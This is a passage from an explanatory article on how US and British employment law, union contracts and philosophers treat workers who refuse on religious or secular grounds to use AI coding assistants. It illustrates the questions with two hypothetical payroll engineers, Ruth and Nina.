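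The Eighth Circuit disagreed in *EEOC v. North Memorial Health Care* (2018). A Minnesota hospital withdrew a job offer to a Seventh-day Adventist nurse after she asked not to work on Friday nights. The judges held that asking for an accommodation is not in itself opposing discrimination, so she could not claim retaliation. She could still have claimed that the hospital rejected her because of her religion. An engineer in that circuit who was punished for requesting an accommodation would also be safer suing for religious discrimination than for retaliation.

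Neither Maus nor Durman has reported being punished. Durman said in an interview that he was pleased with how the university had treated him and that his friends and family were supportive. But he gave the interview less than two months after the approval, and neither he nor Maus has yet described an annual review under the new arrangement.

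## What can a worker do whose objection is not religious?

Suppose Ruth and Nina both maintain payroll software for a company in North Carolina, and both refuse to use its new coding assistant because of the electricity and water data centres use. Ruth is a Unitarian Universalist who believes her religion forbids her to take part in harming the Earth. Nina has no religion. She regards AI companies as a political problem and wants workers to boycott their products until governments limit their emissions.

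Title VII may require the company to excuse Ruth, but it probably doesn't help Nina. The law also protects people who have no religion, as the EEOC confirms, but this would help Nina only if her manager were punishing her for being an atheist rather than for not using the software.

Nina's position would improve if she sincerely thought that using AI was gravely wrong. Under *Seeger* and *Welsh*, a deep moral conviction can count as religious, but support for a boycott probably wouldn't, because a boycott is a political tactic. Many people hold both moral and political views, so Nina should work out what she believes before she writes to her employer, and she shouldn't claim a faith she lacks.

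Without a protected belief, Nina can lose her job for refusing to use AI. In every state except Montana, employment is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. The company wouldn't have to show that excusing her would cause it any hardship.

Many states' courts make an exception for workers who refuse to break the law. In *Coman v. Thomas Manufacturing* (1989), the North Carolina Supreme Court let a truck driver sue after he refused to exceed the federal limit on driving hours or falsify his logs. An engineer might make a similar argument if her manager told her to paste customers' records into a chatbot in breach of a privacy law. Using an ordinary coding assistant is legal, so the exception wouldn't cover Nina.

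### Acting with colleagues

Nina has more protection if some of her colleagues share her concerns. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working lives, even if they have no union. *Concerted activity*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, gives examples such as discussing working conditions with a colleague, circulating a petition and going to the media together. An employer may not dismiss, discipline or threaten people for this. *AI and the Workplace* (Sargeant, Tapuro and VanFleteren, 2026) warns employers that the Act may cover employees who jointly raise concerns about AI, whether or not anyone mentions religion.

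Software engineers have used this law. Vermont Information Processing, which builds software for the beverage industry, dismissed four employees over a spreadsheet in which staff shared their salaries. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Board's order in favour of the engineer who had created and circulated the spreadsheet. Bloomberg Law reports that the court set aside the findings on the other three because the Board had gone beyond its original complaint.

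The employees' concern has to relate to their own interests at work. A petition about the assistant doubling everyone's reviewing, or against tying bonuses to its use, would very likely qualify, but one about the climate might not. In April the Board upheld the dismissal of a Korean Resource Center employee who had sent an email about one of the organisation's projects. The email was concerted activity, but according to Bloomberg Law it wasn't for his co-workers' mutual aid, and he also lost protection because of its language.

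Criticism on a political subject can still be protected, however. Zheliabovskii (2026) reports in *NLRB* that an administrative law judge ruled for an employee whom Apex Fintech Solutions had fired for criticising its diversity programmes on LinkedIn. Nina could presumably criticise her company's AI policy in public too, if she tied her criticism to working conditions.

Nina would be at greater risk if she complained alone. In May the Board ruled against an Apple employee whose mass emails about management it regarded as "personal gripes", according to Bloomberg Law. It also upheld GE Appliances' dismissal of an employee who objected to compulsory overtime, because the resistance was not concerted activity. One person's complaint can still count as concerted activity if she is trying to start group action with her colleagues. The NLRB's *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for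 Determining Concerted Activity* describes a 2023 decision in which the Board said it would consider all the circumstances when judging this. Nina would therefore be safer talking to her team before she emails her manager.

The company may not punish her for a protected petition, but it can keep the rule and refuse her an exemption. If she and her colleagues refuse to use the assistant while carrying on with the rest of their work, the Board treats that as a partial strike. The Act doesn't protect partial strikes, because employees who stay on the job can't choose which instructions to follow.

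The Act does protect a complete walkout. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union workers who had left a bitterly cold machine shop without permission. Nina would have more legal protection if she walked out with her team over the AI rule than if she stayed at her desk and wrote code by hand. Walking out is still risky, since an employer can permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions.

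The Act excludes supervisors and government employees. Nina would lose its protection if she became a team leader with real power to discipline staff, and David Durman never had it, because he works for a state university.

### What a union contract can do

A union can negotiate a right to refuse that the Act doesn't give. The clearest example is the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers. It reached its agreement with the studios in 2023, after a 148-day strike. The Los Angeles Times (2023) counted the AI terms among the writers' hard-fought victories.

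The Writers Guild of America West's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains how those terms work. A company can't require a writer to use AI software such as ChatGPT for her writing. She may choose to use it if the company consents and she follows its policies. The company must tell her if any material it gives her came from AI. It also can't hand her an unpublished AI-written screenplay and pay her only for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the first writer.

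The current agreement keeps all of this and runs until 1 May 2030, according to the WGA. It also requires a company to notify the guild in writing when it licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system.

A writer doesn't need a reason to refuse to use AI. She may object because of her faith or her politics, or because she thinks chatbots write badly, and nobody tests her sincerity. The studio also can't claim undue hardship. In these respects her right is stronger than Ruth's.

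But the right covers only her own use of AI. A studio may still ask her to work on a draft written by AI, provided it tells her so. Writers also move from project to project, and a writer who suspects that a studio passed her over for refusing AI would find it hard to prove.

Inside Higher Ed has similarly promised its journalists that it won't require them to use AI to complete their work, according to NewsGuild-CWA (2025). Many other AI clauses restrict management without giving individuals a right to refuse. ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, agreed to notify the union when AI might affect its members' work and to bargain over the effects on request. CODE-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA Collective Bargaining Yields First-of-its-Kind Tentative Agreement with Microsoft* also lists six principles, such as transparency and accountability, but none of them would let a programmer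 refuse a tool that the rest of her team uses.

Such clauses can still have force. Politico's contract required managers to warn the union and negotiate before using AI in ways that significantly changed employees' duties. The union took the company to arbitration for introducing tools without doing so, and Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that management dismantled the tools.

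Other employers refuse to give up any control over their use of AI. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed language on AI and may use AI "in its sole discretion". The union can raise concerns in a committee, and Harvard will bargain over the effects as far as the law requires.

Few programmers can use this route, because unions represent only 4.4% of American workers in computer occupations, compared with 11.2% of all American workers, according to Axios. Even in a unionised office, Nina would need to persuade colleagues who may like the assistant, since a union can trade one member's wish for something more members want.

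A union contract might still help her indirectly. Most allow dismissal only for just cause, so she would no longer be employed at will. But arbitrators generally expect an employee to obey an order and file a grievance afterwards, unless the order is dangerous or illegal. She could lose her job for refusing outright, even if the union later proved that the company had broken the contract.

### Philosophical belief in Great Britain

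Nina would have a better claim in Great Britain, where the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. (Northern Ireland has a separate law, which also covers political opinion.)

The leading case involved a belief close to hers. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, alleged that it had dismissed him because he believed people must urgently cut carbon emissions to avoid catastrophe. Grainger said he was redundant. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that his belief could qualify. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) sets out the five criteria that the judge drew from earlier cases:

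1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, and not an opinion based on the information currently available.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and consistent with other people's fundamental rights.

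A belief can meet these criteria even if it is political or rests on science. But Nicholson won only the right to continue his claim. He still had to face cross-examination about whether his belief was genuine and show that it was the reason for his dismissal.

In January 2020 Judge Postle ruled that ethical veganism is a protected belief, in the Employment Tribunal's *Mr J Casamitjana Costa v The League Against Cruel Sports* (2020). The League, an animal welfare charity, had dismissed Jordi Casamitjana, an ethical vegan, in 2018 after he wrote to colleagues about its pension arrangements. The charity had conceded that ethical veganism is protected, but the judge still read 1,239 pages of evidence. Casamitjana would not eat figs, because a wasp larva might remain inside, and he walked short distances rather than take a bus that might hit insects.

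The judge held that Casamitjana's belief counted even if he sometimes fell short of it or used an animal product when there was no alternative. The ruling doesn't bind other tribunals, and nobody decided whether the charity had discriminated against him. The parties settled in March 2020, and the charity stated that he had done nothing wrong, according to the Employment Tribunal's consent judgment.

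#### Would a refusal of AI qualify?

No British tribunal has ruled on opposition to AI, according to *The AI Conscientious Objector*, an article by the payroll and HR company Cintra. An employee of one of Cintra's clients objected to an AI awareness session, calling themselves a "conscientious objector to AI".

A tribunal would probably accept that Nina's concern is genuine and that climate change is a weighty subject. Her belief should also meet the requirement of being worthy of respect in a democratic society. In *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this requirement excludes only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism.

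It is harder to show that an objection is a belief and not an opinion. If Nina says that coding assistants use too much electricity at the moment, that is an opinion, because more efficient chips could change it next year. Her case would be stronger if she believed, like Nicholson, that everyone has a duty to cut emissions and must live accordingly. She would then need to show that she lives that way. A tribunal would want to know how she travels and heats her home, and why she streams films from the same kind of data centre that coding assistants use.

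Tribunals do reject claims of philosophical belief. One ruled that a woman's fear of catching Covid-19 and need to protect herself and others did not amount to such a belief, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Fear of catching Covid-19 not a philosophical belief*. Another rejected a man's objection to face masks based on "freedom, dignity, bodily autonomy and integrity", and Edge (2025) reports that a High Court judge upheld the decision on appeal. Kingsley Napley's *Efficiency in the public sector* (2016) describes a third case, in which a tribunal found that a police employee's belief in the efficient use of public money failed three of the five criteria, though the appeal tribunal told it to reconsider. An engineer whose only complaint is that AI makes software worse would have a similar problem.

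Nina would also have to show a clear and direct link between her belief and her refusal. The appeal tribunal confirmed this requirement in *London Ambulance Service v Garrett* (2026), according to the law firm Birketts. The broader her belief, the more she would have to explain the link. For example, if she believes she has a duty to cut emissions but drives to work, it isn't obvious why that duty would rule out using a coding assistant.

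#### The employer's defence of proportionality

Having a protected belief doesn't give Nina a right to refuse. If the company disciplines everyone who won't use the assistant, whatever their reason, it can argue that it acted because of her refusal, not her belief. Joe Anderson, a school employee who was also the elected mayor of Liverpool, lost his case for a similar reason. According to Brightmine, a tribunal accepted his belief in public service but found that the school would have dismissed anyone else who was equally unavailable for work.

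Nina's better argument is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a general rule puts people who share a belief at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. She would have to show that the rule disadvantages others with her belief, which would be a problem if no one else holds it. The company would then have to prove that the rule was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A tribunal would consider the company's aim, whether the rule serves it, whether a milder rule would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to people like her.

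Believers often lose at this stage. In *Mba v Merton* (2013), a Christian care worker who would not work on Sundays lost in the Court of Appeal because the children's home had no practical alternative. In *Mackereth v Department for Work and Pensions* (2022), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that the department could require a doctor assessing benefit claimants to use transgender claimants' chosen pronouns, despite his religious objection.

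Nina's company would need a reason as concrete as the one in *Mba*. Delivering payroll software on time is a legitimate aim, but saving money is not enough by itself. If Nina meets her deadlines by hand, a rule that everyone must use the assistant looks excessive, because the company could judge engineers on their finished work. If she builds AI agents and can't test them without running them, the rule is easy to justify. Nina is often likely to get the same result as Ruth would under *Groff*, though British employers have no separate duty to accommodate beliefs.

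Cintra's client had a fairly strong position because it asked staff only to learn about AI and draft one letter with it. The employee could attend and watch someone else write the letter.

British employees have another protection that Nina lacks in North Carolina. After two years in a job (falling to six months in January 2027), an employee can challenge a dismissal as unfair, whatever her beliefs. Refusing a reasonable instruction can be a fair reason to dismiss her, but the employer has to follow a fair procedure first.

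### Does religion deserve the privilege?

The American rule treats Ruth better than Nina, although they refuse the same tool and would cost the company the same. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected to this sort of distinction in *Welsh*. He cast the fifth vote for Welsh, but he thought the other four justices had misread the statute and that Congress had plainly meant to exempt only believers in a god. He considered that exemption unconstitutional because Congress, though it could have drafted every objector, could not excuse some and prefer religious conscience to equally strong secular conscience.

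Harlan's view did not become the law. The Supreme Court has since allowed governments to accommodate religion without offering the same to everyone else, and in *Groff* neither side asked it to end religious accommodation at work.

In *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013), the philosopher Brian Leiter argues that the usual reasons for toleration, such as the harm of forcing people to act against their conscience, apply to secular conscience too. He compares a Sikh boy who must carry a ceremonial dagger to school with a boy whose family has handed down a knife for generations as a mark of identity. Courts may protect only the Sikh boy. Leiter thinks religion differs mainly in combining absolute commands with beliefs insulated from evidence, and he sees no reason to reward that combination.

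Leiter, whom people quote on behalf of workers like Nina, concludes that the state should generally refuse exemptions, religious or not, when they shift burdens onto other people. He is writing about public law, but if his argument were applied to an office, Ruth could lose her exemption without Nina gaining one. It would allow both exemptions only if nobody else had to take on their work.

Jocelyn Maclure and Charles Taylor would instead extend protection to nonreligious convictions. In *Secularism and Freedom of Conscience* (2011), they distinguish the convictions that give a person's life meaning and direction from ordinary preferences. Someone who has to act against a core conviction loses part of her integrity, whether the conviction comes from scripture or philosophy. They would protect Nina if her environmentalism shapes her life as veganism shapes Casamitjana's, but not if she just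 finds the assistant irritating.

A Canadian case shows the appeal of this view. Jack Maurice, a prisoner, received vegetarian meals as a member of the Hare Krishna faith. He left the faith but still thought it wrong to eat meat, and the prison stopped the meals. In *Maurice v. Canada* (2002), a federal judge ruled for him on the ground of freedom of conscience. Under a rule that protected only religion, he would have lost his vegetarian meals even though his objection to meat was as strong as before.

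Britain comes close to what Maclure and Taylor want. Lord Nicholls, whom the Employment Tribunal quoted in Casamitjana's case, put religious and secular beliefs on "an equal footing". In practice, the two are treated less equally. The appeal tribunal in *Grainger* said that a religious claimant may only need to show that she belongs to a religion, whereas one with a philosophical belief will probably be cross-examined.

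Defenders of a special right for religion have several replies. The legal scholar Michael McConnell argues that believers answer to an authority they regard as higher than the state, so the law puts them in a conflict they can't settle by changing their minds. James Madison made a similar argument in 1785. Andrew Koppelman, another legal scholar, thinks religion is a useful rough category because it covers many goods, such as meaning, community and moral discipline, that no law could list one by one. Another reason is that governments and employers have often persecuted religious minorities.

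McConnell's argument fits a worker who believes God has forbidden her to use AI. It fits Ruth poorly if she doesn't believe in God, yet US law still protects her. Koppelman better explains why she qualifies, but that explanation could also cover Nina, who may have found meaning and community in the environmental movement.

The historical argument works well for Sabbath cases. Employers built the working week around the Christian Sunday, so a Jewish or Adventist employee who asks for Saturday off wants what most Christians got without asking. But the rules on coding assistants weren't built around any religion, and they put Ruth at no disadvantage that Nina doesn't share. For AI at least, Maclure and Taylor have the better case. Where the law already protects serious moral convictions that don't involve a god, there is little reason to deny Nina that protection if her conviction is as serious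 as Ruth's.

#### "Take another job"

A common reply to both women is that nobody forces them to work there. This has some merit, because the company pays for their time, and an engineer who joins a firm that makes only AI agents should expect it to ask her to use one.

Expecting workers to leave is less fair to people whose employers changed the job after hiring them. Gerald Groff joined the Postal Service before it delivered parcels on Sundays, and many programmers took their jobs before coding assistants existed. Leaving may also mean losing health insurance or moving house. If most software companies come to require AI, programmers who object to using it may have to change professions.

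Another problem with the reply is that an employer could give it to anyone who wants to keep the Sabbath. Congress rejected it for religion when it made accommodation a duty. In *Eweida v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights more sensibly treated an employee's freedom to resign as one factor to weigh, where earlier rulings had often treated it as a complete answer. For Nina, that would mean asking how many comparable jobs still let people write code by hand.

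#### Insincere claims

Employers also worry that a broad right would attract people who simply dislike the software. This worry has some basis, because religious discrimination charges rose more than sixfold in a year when many employers imposed vaccine mandates, and the objectors were probably not all sincere.

Fewer people may be tempted to fake a religious objection to AI. In METR's second experiment, many developers kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Someone who faked a conviction to avoid using AI at work would have to do more by hand, and perhaps give up chatbots at home in case a colleague noticed.

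British tribunal cases also show that judges can test secular beliefs, though the test favours people who can document their lives. Casamitjana had a lawyer, an expert from the Vegan Society and decades of work in animal protection. A warehouse worker with the same convictions might have trouble documenting them.

A company could avoid the inquiry by following the writers' contract and letting anyone refuse to use AI, as long as they still meet their targets. If too many people refused, it could ask them to accept less popular work in return, such as fixing old code or answering weekend alerts. The United States similarly required conscientious objectors to do two years of civilian service. The company would have to be more careful with Ruth, because Title VII forbids it to penalise her for her religion.
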